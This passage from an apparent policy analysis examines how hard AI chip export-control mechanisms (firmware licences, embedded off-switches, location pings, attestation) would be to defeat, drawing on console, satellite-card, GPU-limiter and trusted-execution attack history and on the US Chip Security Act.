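Attacking each chip takes equipment and technicians' time as well as money. Suppose an attack occupies a set of laboratory equipment for two weeks per chip. Even an attacker with enough money would need more than 3,800 sets, and the technicians to run them, to unlock 100,000 chips in a year.

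Chips ruined during an attack add to its cost too, but at current prices they add less than we might expect. A B300 costs about $69,000 in the United States, while a buyer in China who pays $3 million for an eight-chip server pays $375,000 a chip. Before research and smuggling costs, a smuggler could ruin four of every five chips and still make a small profit on the fifth.

### Making attackers start again on each chip

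Rohlf made essentially this argument when he wrote that defeating a mechanism must be extremely costly, with the attack "at best scaling linearly" with the number of chips. A memory flaw in firmware that every chip shares would allow a class break, which brings *m* close to zero. If the attacker must instead build custom equipment and extract a different cryptographic key from each chip, much of the cost counts toward *m*.

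A physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences in manufacturing, can give each chip its own key. Two chips of the same design produce different outputs, so a key taken from one can't be used to impersonate another.

Rohlf's condition is necessary but not sufficient. The cost of a $500-per-chip attack rises linearly with the number of chips, but the attack would still be worthwhile for every AI chip in the table. The cost must rise steeply enough with the number of chips to exceed *V*. It may also fall with practice, since anyone who repeats Gaasedelen's attack can start from his settings.

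Unique keys also protect only the functions that use them. They make it harder to forge a chip's attestation report, but someone who can make the chip skip its licence check doesn't need its key. Unique keys don't help much either if a single firmware flaw reveals every chip's key.

Rohlf added that an adversary will take the shortest path to the computing power it needs, so the mechanism offers no protection if comparable chips lack it. A buyer won't pay more to unlock a chip than to get an equivalent one without a lock. For some years after locks are introduced, the older chips already in use would therefore hold *V* down, but only by giving buyers a way around the control.

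### A licence in firmware

The quickest design to deploy puts the check in firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence as a small signed file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

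The chip checks that the licence carries the chip's identity number, that the regulator's signature is genuine, and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before. It then records the licence number, so the owner can't reuse the licence, and counts down the allowance as it works.

This needs only firmware verification, a way to stop old firmware from being reinstalled, and a little memory that the owner can't easily alter. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100, launched in 2022, already has all three. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and said that an update could add the licence to chips already sold.

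Petrie concedes that the design can't stop physical attacks and gives priority to preventing cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips. But such attacks are most likely in firmware, and owners can keep a flawed release by refusing updates. The signing keys are another shared weakness, because anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, so that a thief would need more than one key.

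### Thousands of switches in one chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes moving the check into the silicon and repeating it thousands of times. The chip would contain many small "security blocks", each handling a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right place.

Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, usually through the chip's owner. The issuer signs a licence for that number alone, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit and increases its allowance if the signature is genuine. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and when none is left, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

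The main design stores no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract. The attacker must instead disable the blocks themselves without damaging the circuits beside them. Attackers usually have to succeed only once, but Petrie hopes to make them succeed thousands of times on each chip.

Rough arithmetic shows why this could work. Suppose each attempt to bypass a block has a 99.9% chance of succeeding without damaging the chip. If the attempts are independent, the chance of bypassing all 10,000 blocks is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. If the attacker needed to bypass only half the blocks, the chance would rise to about one in 150. With a 99.99% success rate per block, the attacker would bypass all 10,000 more than a third of the time. The protection depends heavily on how reliable the attacker's tools are.

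It also depends on the attempts being independent, and many wouldn't be. The blocks are copies of one circuit, so a mistake in how they check signatures would affect every block on every chip, as would the theft of the issuer's key. An owner might also find a way to run useful calculations through parts of the chip that no block controls, and that flaw would be permanent. Repeating the block raises *m* only for attackers who have to alter the silicon, not for those who find a shared flaw.

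Petrie suggests building several kinds of block into a chip, including some that use secret keys and some that use no cryptography, so that no single flaw would defeat them all. Different batches of chips could also have different issuer's keys. Each addition would give the designers more to check.

| | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | In firmware shared by all chips of a model | In thousands of circuits on each chip |
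| Cheapest way to defeat many chips | A firmware flaw or a stolen key | A flaw shared by the blocks or a stolen key |
| Physical attack | Might need only one weak point per chip | Would have to defeat most of the blocks |
| Extra chip area | None | About 0.5% for 10,000 blocks |
| Time | Under a year to deploy | Roughly 4 to 8 years to replace older chips |

The area estimate assumes each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. That is cheap if the estimate holds, since Petrie and Aarne guess in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that operators would tolerate added costs of 1 to 2% in typical cases and perhaps 5% to satisfy regulations. But the transistor count leaves out the work of fitting thousands of new parts into a crowded design. A faulty block could also stop an honest owner's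 chip from working.

The delay is the larger drawback. Petrie and Aarne estimated that adding hardware changes to all leading designs might take one to four years, and that it might take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stopped being useful for leading AI work. They were writing about a related mechanism, but the off-switches would need the same kind of redesign. Firmware licences could cover part of that gap, and Petrie designed them so that later hardware could use the same approval process.

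Nobody knows what attacking the off-switches would cost. Petrie's paper reports no prototype and no attempt to break one. It mainly considers an attack by a covert project with $1 billion, and aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Spread over 10,000 chips, $1 billion is $100,000 each, which is well below the November premium on a B300. If *V* were $300,000, the blocks would have to add more than $200,000 per chip to the project's costs to make it lose money. Paying a team well to attack a test chip would give a better idea of whether that is realistic.

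### What changes when AI does the skilled work

Estimates of *F* usually come from the cost of past attacks, in which experts did most of the work by hand. Recent records for factoring RSA challenge numbers suggest that those costs are out of date. RSA is a widely used form of public-key cryptography, and anyone who can split its large public number into two primes can work out the private key. The February 2020 record stood until Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026, according to Gudipati (2026) in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Lu used Devin, an AI coding agent. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude (*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, PostQuantum.com, September 2026).

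The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and ran it on idle machines, without needing new mathematics. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, puts the security of an 862-bit RSA key at only 74 bits, so breaking it takes about as much work as guessing an ordinary 74-bit key. Designers can choose longer keys. The more important change for chip locks is that a single engineer with an AI agent and spare computers could do a task that had needed scarce specialists.

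AI gave similar help to the hackers who broke the Switch 2 and the Xbox One. If AI cut *F* to a tenth, every figure in the last column of the first table would also fall to a tenth. Sixteen B300s, or two servers, would then be enough to recover the cost at November's prices.

AI probably reduces *m* less when an attacker must open each chip and alter its circuits, because much of that cost is equipment and physical work. But AI could find a software attack that makes the physical one unnecessary. Firmware licences look especially exposed, since AI makes their flaws cheaper to find and the attack then costs almost nothing to repeat. This strengthens the case for designs that force attackers to physically alter every chip they want to unlock.

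Defenders can use the same AI tools, and they can start earlier. A chip maker has the source code and circuit designs, which an outsider would have to steal or reconstruct, and a flaw found before manufacture costs little to fix. Small circuits should be easier to check thoroughly than large programs, which may favour Petrie's blocks. But the maker has to finalise the silicon before selling the chip, while attackers can keep examining a chip sold in 2026 with the better AI tools of 2029.

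Petrie also proposed paying outside researchers to report flaws, perhaps through DARPA, the US defence research agency, which was already running a $20 million AI cybersecurity competition. These rewards would compete with offers from smugglers. By the formula, a smuggler with 2,000 chips, each worth $300,000 more unlocked, could pay almost $600 million without losing money for an attack that was reliable and cheap to carry out. Many researchers would report the flaw for far less, but one willing to sell it to smugglers would need a reason besides the reward not to, such as a good chance of getting caught.

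## Can detecting a break make up for failing to prevent it?

The attacker's calculation has so far left out the chance of getting caught. Even after an attacker breaks a protection, it may still be useful if the seller or a government finds out in time and can penalize the attacker.

### Two sellers that struck back

By 2009 many Xbox 360 owners had modified their disc drives to play copied games. Microsoft could look for signs of this whenever a console connected to Xbox Live, its online gaming service. In November 2009, around the release of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, it barred the modified consoles it had found from the service. Microsoft said they were a small percentage of the service's roughly 20 million users, while press estimates ranged from 600,000 to a million consoles.

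The ban applied to the console, not the player's account, so an owner could get back online by buying another console. Banned consoles soon appeared in second-hand listings. They still played copied games offline, and hackers later released altered drive software that Microsoft would find harder to detect. The ban mainly hurt people who played online.

DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, could go further because the smart cards in its receivers had to take updates from the satellite, even after pirates had reprogrammed them to unlock every channel. Over several months, DirecTV sent out small pieces of code that seemed harmless. On 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, it sent a final signal that permanently disabled the altered cards. By one widely repeated estimate, this disabled 100,000 cards in an evening, or 98% of the hacked cards in use.

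Some pirates revived their cards with an extra circuit board. Others moved to DirecTV's next series of cards, which hackers also broke. DirecTV had replaced that series too by 2004, and no widely used hack of its successor seems to have followed. The strike itself gave DirecTV some time, but the new cards probably did more lasting good.

Both companies controlled something the pirates still wanted, either online play or the television signal. A smuggled AI chip can run for years without contacting its maker, so a government that discovers the smuggling usually has to pursue the people involved rather than the chip.

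### What getting caught costs

Let *p* be the chance that attackers get caught and *L* what they then lose per chip. The expected loss is *pL*. A 30% chance of losing $40,000 costs $12,000 on average, which outweighs a $10,000 gain even if the attack itself is free. Adding this to the earlier formula, the attack pays only when

*F*/*N* + *m* + *pL* < *V*.

The table leaves out research costs, keeps *m* at $500, and gives the chance of getting caught at which an attacker would break even.

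| Gain from unlocking one chip (*V*) | If caught, loses $40,000 | If caught, loses $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 24% | 2.4% |
| $31,000 | 76% | 7.6% |
| $306,000 | Not even certainty is enough | 76% |

The last row uses November's full premium on a B300 in China, and $400,000 is a little more than the chip cost there. At those prices, even losing the chip would deter a smuggler only if it was likely. Prison would raise *L* considerably, but a shell company with no assets and an untraceable owner has almost nothing to lose.

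The formula leaves out the possibility that the attacker also loses the gain itself, but that can happen only if the defender acts quickly. In the earlier example, where a chip's value falls 2.5-fold a year, someone who uses a chip for eighteen months before losing it has had about 75% of its five-year value.

Detection gives the defender one advantage over film studios, which lose if even one of a million owners breaks their DRM. A smuggler with 2,000 chips may lose everything if one chip exposes the scheme. If each chip independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86%. Repeating a check helps in a similar way. A monthly check with only a 3% chance of catching someone each time has about a 31% chance of catching them within a year.

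### Tamper evidence, and who would fear it

Tamper resistance makes a device hard to alter. Tamper evidence means that anyone who alters it leaves a mark they can't remove or fake. Tamper evidence is easier to achieve because the designer doesn't have to keep the attacker out.

CNAS proposed starting with firmware updates, as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident chips would follow, and later generations of chips would move closer to full tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for inspections.

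A tamper mark on the chip is useful only if somebody inspects it, and it records only physical tampering. An owner who defeats the licence check through a software flaw may leave the case and its seals untouched. Remote attestation might reveal the altered software, unless the attack has compromised the attestation too. A chip could also erase its private key when someone opens it. Remote verifiers would then notice that it could no longer sign reports, but they couldn't tell tampering from an ordinary failure.

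How much of this is enough depends on the owner. CNAS distinguished three settings:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, owners have little reason to attack their own chips. A cloud company with a reputation to protect might be an example, and ordinary commercial security may be enough.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, owners would cheat if they could hide it. Here tamper evidence and inspections can replace some of the tamper resistance.
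- In an openly adversarial setting, owners don't mind if others know. Evidence won't stop them, so the chip has to withstand the attack.

When a Malaysian shell company buys a chip, its directors want to look honest, at least until the inspection is over. Once the same chip reaches a data centre in China, its new owner may have no reason to hide anything from American officials.

### Timing a reply

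Location verification is meant to detect that move. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number to sign and return, and the time this takes sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal takes at least 17 milliseconds to go there and back. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,200 kilometres and can't be in Shenzhen. A reply after 30 milliseconds would fit either place. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the straightest route, so a chip always looks further away than it is. Each millisecond the chip takes to compute its signature adds another 150 kilometres to the apparent distance.

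Using several landmarks narrows the area where a chip could be, because the chip must lie within a maximum distance of each one. The landmarks have to be close to the chips, particularly near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond to show that a chip is not in China.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concedes that this is much less precise than GPS. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives an accuracy of about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shenzhen, but not Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

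An owner can delay the chip's replies, which widens the area where the chip could be, but AI Frontiers points out that an area covering the whole globe is itself suspicious. Faking a nearer position would require the chip's private key.

A correct location ping also doesn't show who is using a chip or for what, which officials may want to know. Hoefer argued in Tech Policy Press that a chip in a Singapore server could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

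### When a chip stops answering

A smuggler's simplest response is to disconnect the chip from the landmarks. Disconnection is some evidence of smuggling, because honest owners usually have no reason to do it. But chips also stop responding because they break, sit in a warehouse or lose their network connection.

Suppose a company exports 100,000 chips and smugglers take 1,000 of them, all of which go silent. If 4% of the other 99,000 are also silent in a given month, officials will have 4,960 silent chips to explain. About 20% of these will be smuggled, compared with 1% of all the exported chips, so about four in five alarms will be false.

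Officials could wait three months before acting on a chip's silence. If only 0.5% of the chips that weren't smuggled stay silent that long, two-thirds of the chips still silent are smuggled. But by then the smugglers have had three months to use the chips and close the shell company.

False alarms can harm honest people. After its 2001 strike, DirecTV obtained the customer lists of shops that sold equipment for programming smart cards, and sent more than 100,000 buyers letters accusing them of piracy and demanding money. Some had bought the equipment for legitimate work. In 2004, after pressure from EFF and others, DirecTV agreed to stop suing people merely for owning the equipment.

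Somebody therefore has to visit the data centre. Officials can stop investigating if the silent chip is there and broken, but an empty building gives them a lead. They don't need to check every chip, because if a tenth of a shipment is missing, asking to see 20 chips chosen at random by serial number has about an 88% chance of revealing the loss. This requires a reliable list of who should have which chip, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends a central registry for that purpose.

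Inspections alone have the opposite weakness. The Malaysian smuggler's chips left for China only after the inspectors had seen them. Regular pings would have shown that something had changed, but couldn't have brought the chips back.

### What CSET found

The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Tracking AI Chips* compares inspections, video checks, inventory software, GPS and other methods on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria.

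CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost-effectiveness of pings and inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one guess about prices or smuggling rates, though all the scenarios could share a mistaken assumption. CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections.

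CSET called the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial", a less optimistic view than IAPS's earlier estimate of under $1 million to set up and maintain a software-only system for several years. The two may differ partly because they count different things. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS also estimated that 100 to 500 new landmark servers would be needed, at about $25,000 a year each. That is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or about the price of one to four smuggled B300 servers in November. Renting servers might be cheaper, as a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 did with Google's. Inspectors and investigators would cost extra.

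CSET expected two benefits, leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. Feldgoise called the amount of smuggling this would deter "unknowable". Officials don't know how much smuggling there is. Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but researchers have to infer the total from schemes already exposed.

The researchers also warned that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that limit its net value and had received too little attention. They recommended letting companies try different methods before the government settles on one. They also said that a single body should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that a certified third party should run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

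That last recommendation matters because Nvidia both sells the chips and provides Fleet Intelligence. Fleet Intelligence combines data from the servers with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia hasn't said when the new requirement for overseas cloud providers will start, Voltgrid News reported.

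### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching bill in the House. Despite its reputation as a tracking law, it would not necessarily require pings. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination;
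- periodic certification by an American company that it still controls its chips securely;
- pings from a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) examines the version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. Within the same year, the Commerce Department would have to issue a rule requiring companies to tell it when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering, after a reasonable time for repairs. The Act wouldn't treat a failure to confirm a chip's location as proof of smuggling.

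Commerce would also have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not arrive until about four years after the Act passes. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects to these deadlines because the original bill allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. Rehman adds that "periodic" audits needn't be random, which would let owners prepare for them. Commerce could keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but wouldn't have to. Without that record, inspectors would struggle to choose chips at random.

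Huizenga filed a related amendment to the House defence bill in June. The text on the House Rules Committee (2026) website would have the government look for ways to verify whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed". "Accessed" might cover Hoefer's case of a chip that stays in Singapore but is used by someone in China.

The Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026, but it was close. In July senators planned to add it and two other chip bills to their version of the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal wrote that Scott's approval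 was the last one needed and that negotiators might release the final text within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances look good, although its wording could still change.

### Is it feasible, and is it safe?

The Semiconductor Industry Association doubts that tracking is feasible, but Foster said Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", Newsroom America reported. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and Nvidia belongs to the association, so each side has an interest in its own version.

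Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable, but the association could still be partly right. A company can time signals from customers who cooperate without knowing whether the system will work on customers who don't. The bill also allows for this uncertainty, because it requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable" and by techniques that are feasible when it passes.

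Another criticism is that tracking would make honest owners' chips less secure. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* argues that the Act adds an "attack surface", meaning more places where hackers could try to get in. Software that answers outside servers could contain exploitable flaws, and a database of where the world's AI chips are would interest foreign spies. The paper also argues that attaching the Act to the defence bill has inhibited debate.

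The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. But the passage it quotes provides only that nobody may read the Act as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, which is weaker than banning them. The Fund has a stronger argument if it means that tracking doesn't need a kill switch. According to Transformer, timed pings also don't reveal the data a chip is processing. The remaining risk depends on how well chipmakers write the new code and how much access that code has to the rest of the chip.

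Foreign buyers may distrust tracked chips even if the code is sound. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace (2025) that a tracking requirement could backfire if it is meant to preserve American leadership in AI. Customers might turn to Huawei, although its chips were well behind Nvidia's when Transformer discussed this.

### Owners who don't fear exposure

A lead helps only if someone acts on it. Transformer described the Commerce Department's export-control bureau as extremely short of resources, and shell companies often disappear once the chips have moved on. Middlemen do risk punishment, as Singapore has charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly linked to chips for the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the final buyers mostly don't. Traders in China openly advertise restricted servers, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected to be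 punished.

A government that buys chips through its own agents, and is willing to protect those agents, may not care whether Washington finds out. Detection can still reduce the supply to such buyers by making middlemen harder to recruit and showing which resellers to cut off, but it can't do much about chips that have already arrived.

A state might care more about being caught if it had signed a treaty limiting its computing power. It would want the other parties to keep their promises, and an empty rack or a broken seal could end the agreement. That would put the state in CNAS's covertly adversarial setting for as long as it valued the treaty more than the extra chips.

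Detection also helps only if the government doing the checking is willing to act on what it finds. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and he doubted it would care for much longer. Congress has since moved towards tighter controls, but the White House still allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, case by case.

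Foster intends to go beyond detection. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. A licence requirement could stop a chip even if its owner doesn't care about getting caught, but only if the owner can't break the licence check.

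## How far does the consumer record carry over to AI chips?

Games consoles are the best-documented case of owners attacking a licence check, but two other cases are closer to AI chips. Nvidia has tried to limit what owners could do with its graphics chips, and the servers that house AI chips already use remote attestation.

### Nvidia's limit on mining

In early 2021 many people were buying graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid them for doing enormous numbers of calculations, and gamers struggled to find cards. In February Nvidia began selling cards that slowed down when they detected mining. The limiter cut their mining speed by about half, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

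The first version failed within weeks because Nvidia mistakenly published a driver without the limiter, which let owners mine at full speed (PC Gamer, *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*). Nvidia quickly withdrew the driver and in May extended an updated limiter to most of its range.

The update held for longer, but later in 2021 new mining software got the cards to about 70% of full speed, and some miners reached 100% by mining two currencies at once. On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could remove the limit entirely on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). One high-end card went from 85–88 million calculations a second to 117 million, a gain of about a third. Two newer models had a third version of the limiter, and NiceHash later got them to 90% of full speed.

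By then miners had little time left to benefit. Cibean's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* noted that Ethereum was about to switch to a system that didn't need miners, which it did in September 2022. A card sold in May 2021 could therefore mine for about sixteen months. Miners had recovered much of the lost speed long before the full bypass. If a card ran at half speed for three months, at 70% for nine and at full speed for the last four, it did about 74% of the mining it could have done without the limiter.

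The limiter had to detect what the owner was doing, which is harder than checking a licence. Owners got past it with a simple disguise, mining two currencies at once. Some AI proposals have the same problem, since enforcing a rule about training large models requires distinguishing training from other work. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

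Attackers can target the manufacturer as well as the owner's machine. In 2022 hackers threatened to publish Nvidia's driver code and firmware along with a bypass for the limiter, according to *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code*. A maker of licensed AI chips would have to protect its internal systems as carefully as the chips.

### A mining card that became an AI chip

Nvidia also sold cards made only for mining. Its best one, the CMP 170HX, was on sale for $4,500 in October 2021 (Tyson, 2021, *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500*). The card used the same silicon as the A100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, but Nvidia had disabled most of the memory and some of the processing power.

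Miners didn't need the locked memory on Nvidia's mining cards, but AI users did. In August 2026, almost five years later, a free program raised the 8-gigabyte version to 64 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* attributed the interest in unlocking these cards to a memory shortage and high prices for other cards.

In November the hardware researcher Kate Land published a physical modification that went further. *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) reports that it needed $8 to $10 in parts and that nine of the ten cards she examined had a full 80 gigabytes of usable memory. The modified cards scored about 18% higher than a standard A100 on one benchmark. They still lacked the A100's fast links to other chips, which can take more work to restore, according to *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026). Five days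 after Land published the modification, a hobbyist reported repeating the result in nearly 15 hours with help from AI coding tools. Others ruined their attempts partway through.

These reports give a rare real-world figure for the cost of unlocking one chip. At $50 an hour, 15 hours of work plus parts comes to about $760. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack* valued the locked card at $2,500 and an equivalent A100 at $20,000. Even if half the attempts destroyed the card, each success would cost about $6,500, including the price of the destroyed card. The attacker has to repeat the work on every card, but at this cost that does little to deter them.

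The locked card had cost about $250 in August. Some of the tenfold rise probably came from the unlock, as buyers bid for cards they could now convert.

The card is also better evidence than the Xbox One that motive affects how long a lock lasts, because the card's design stayed the same while the hidden memory became far more valuable. But AI tools improved over the same years, so motive may not be the whole explanation.

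Nvidia limited the card to separate a cheap product from an expensive one, not to keep chips from a hostile state, and a control built to do that could be much stronger. But the card shows that permanent settings in the silicon are not enough by themselves, and that an old AI chip can become worth attacking again when new ones are scarce.

### Server chips that trust their host

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator and other software. Cloud companies offer it to customers who want to rent a server without letting the company read their data. The processor encrypts the customer's data in memory and supports remote attestation.

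Nvidia has extended this protection to its AI chips. Ansari wrote in April that it didn't yet work across several chips. But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on the newer Blackwell generation, it also encrypts the links between chips. Supporters of chip controls hoped to build on features like these.

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on such systems: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the equipment for WireTap and TEE.fail at about $1,000. WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail took about 15. Both let an attacker with access to the inside of a server extract a signing key and forge attestation reports that Intel's verification software accepted.

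TEE.fail also affected AI chips. Nvidia's attestation relies on the server's main processor, so an attacker with that processor's key could run AI work without the promised protection, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

The chip companies treated these physical attacks as out of scope, not as failures of their designs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said the research did not change Intel's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said AMD planned no mitigations because it also considered such attacks out of scope. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's system, explains that customers must trust the cloud company not to attack the hardware, though they needn't trust its software. It adds that AMD has begun to narrow what it treats as out of scope.

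That position is reasonable for a cloud customer. The Ritual engineer notes that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical security, so an outsider can't easily spend 15 minutes inside a server. A smuggler's data centre may be just as well guarded, but its guards work for the smuggler, who is the attacker in this case.

### What 2026 added

The attacks have since become cheaper. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts to build a device that works on current Intel and AMD servers. After one short visit to install it, an attacker can do the rest through software. On Intel's system, the researchers used it to pass off a machine running their own software as a trusted one. The $159 excludes research and assembly, but anyone copying the published design can skip most of the research.

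XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's system that needs no physical access. Someone who controls the server's software can read protected data or forge valid attestation reports. I see no way to dismiss this attack as out of scope, because AMD designed the system to resist a hostile operator's software.

 

A software flaw like this may be fixable, but the physical attacks are harder to stop. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that stopping the 2025 attacks requires changes to the memory-encryption hardware inside the processor, and judges that waiting for a robust fix of that kind is not realistic as of 2026. Because the fix requires new hardware, servers already sold will stay vulnerable.

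According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, the weakness exists partly because designers have chosen speed over resistance to physical attack. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of how long a chip would last if its designers had treated the owner as the attacker from the start, as Microsoft did with the Xbox One. But they do show that a government can't rely on today's attestation to hold against a smuggler. Ansari quotes a RAND report's similar conclusion that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

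Intel has proposed a partial remedy in which the company hosting a server signs a statement that it has custody of the machine. Such a statement might reassure a regulator if it came from Google, but it would be worthless as evidence from a shell company in Malaysia.

Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a particular connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Timed signals help because the detour delays the reply.

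### Which attackers does the record cover?

Ansari divides the people who might attack an AI chip into three tiers. The last column of the table adds the closest public evidence.

| Attacker | Likely methods | What the control should achieve | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding fees or reporting rules | Flaws in firmware and licence checks | Make cheating cost more than complying | The mining limiter and most console hacks |
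| Well-funded groups outside government | Physical attacks on selected chips, using equipment anyone can buy | Make cheating cost more than complying | The Xbox One's boot ROM, the CMP 170HX and the server attacks |
| States | Laboratory work on individual chips, or sabotage during manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find | Almost none in public |

The console record is mostly evidence about the company tier, though a few attacks reached the tier of well-funded groups. The people behind those attacks had much less money than Ansari's description of that tier suggests. Land's parts cost about $10, and Gaasedelen was new to hardware attacks when he started on the Xbox One. An ordinary company could probably now attempt the kind of attack that Ansari expects only from a well-funded group.

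Ansari also doubts that security circuits as small as those in Petrie's off-switch design can resist these methods. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to withstand them. If that made each circuit five times larger, ten thousand of them would take up about 2.5% of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5%. That might still be practical, but it would exceed what Petrie and Aarne guessed operators would typically tolerate.

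Ansari argues that laboratory attacks don't scale for states, because altering thousands of chips one by one is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". That depends on the cost per chip, which he doesn't give. At November's prices in China, a buyer could spend up to about $300,000 unlocking each B300 before it became cheaper to buy an unlocked one. The shortage of skilled technicians may limit these attacks more than the cost does.

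He considers sabotage during manufacture the more serious threat. A state that planted a flaw in the design or at the factory would have a class break that worked on every chip in the production run, without searching for a mistake. Console hackers have never had that option, so we can't judge from their record how likely it is to work.

### Why the record may be too hopeful

Rohlf argued that people trying to evade export controls would spend far more than any iPhone hacker. A state can also fund several teams at once and keep paying after years of failure. More money mainly shortens the time until the protection is broken. It doesn't make each chip cheaper to unlock unless a team finds a class break, which is a method that works on every chip of the same design.

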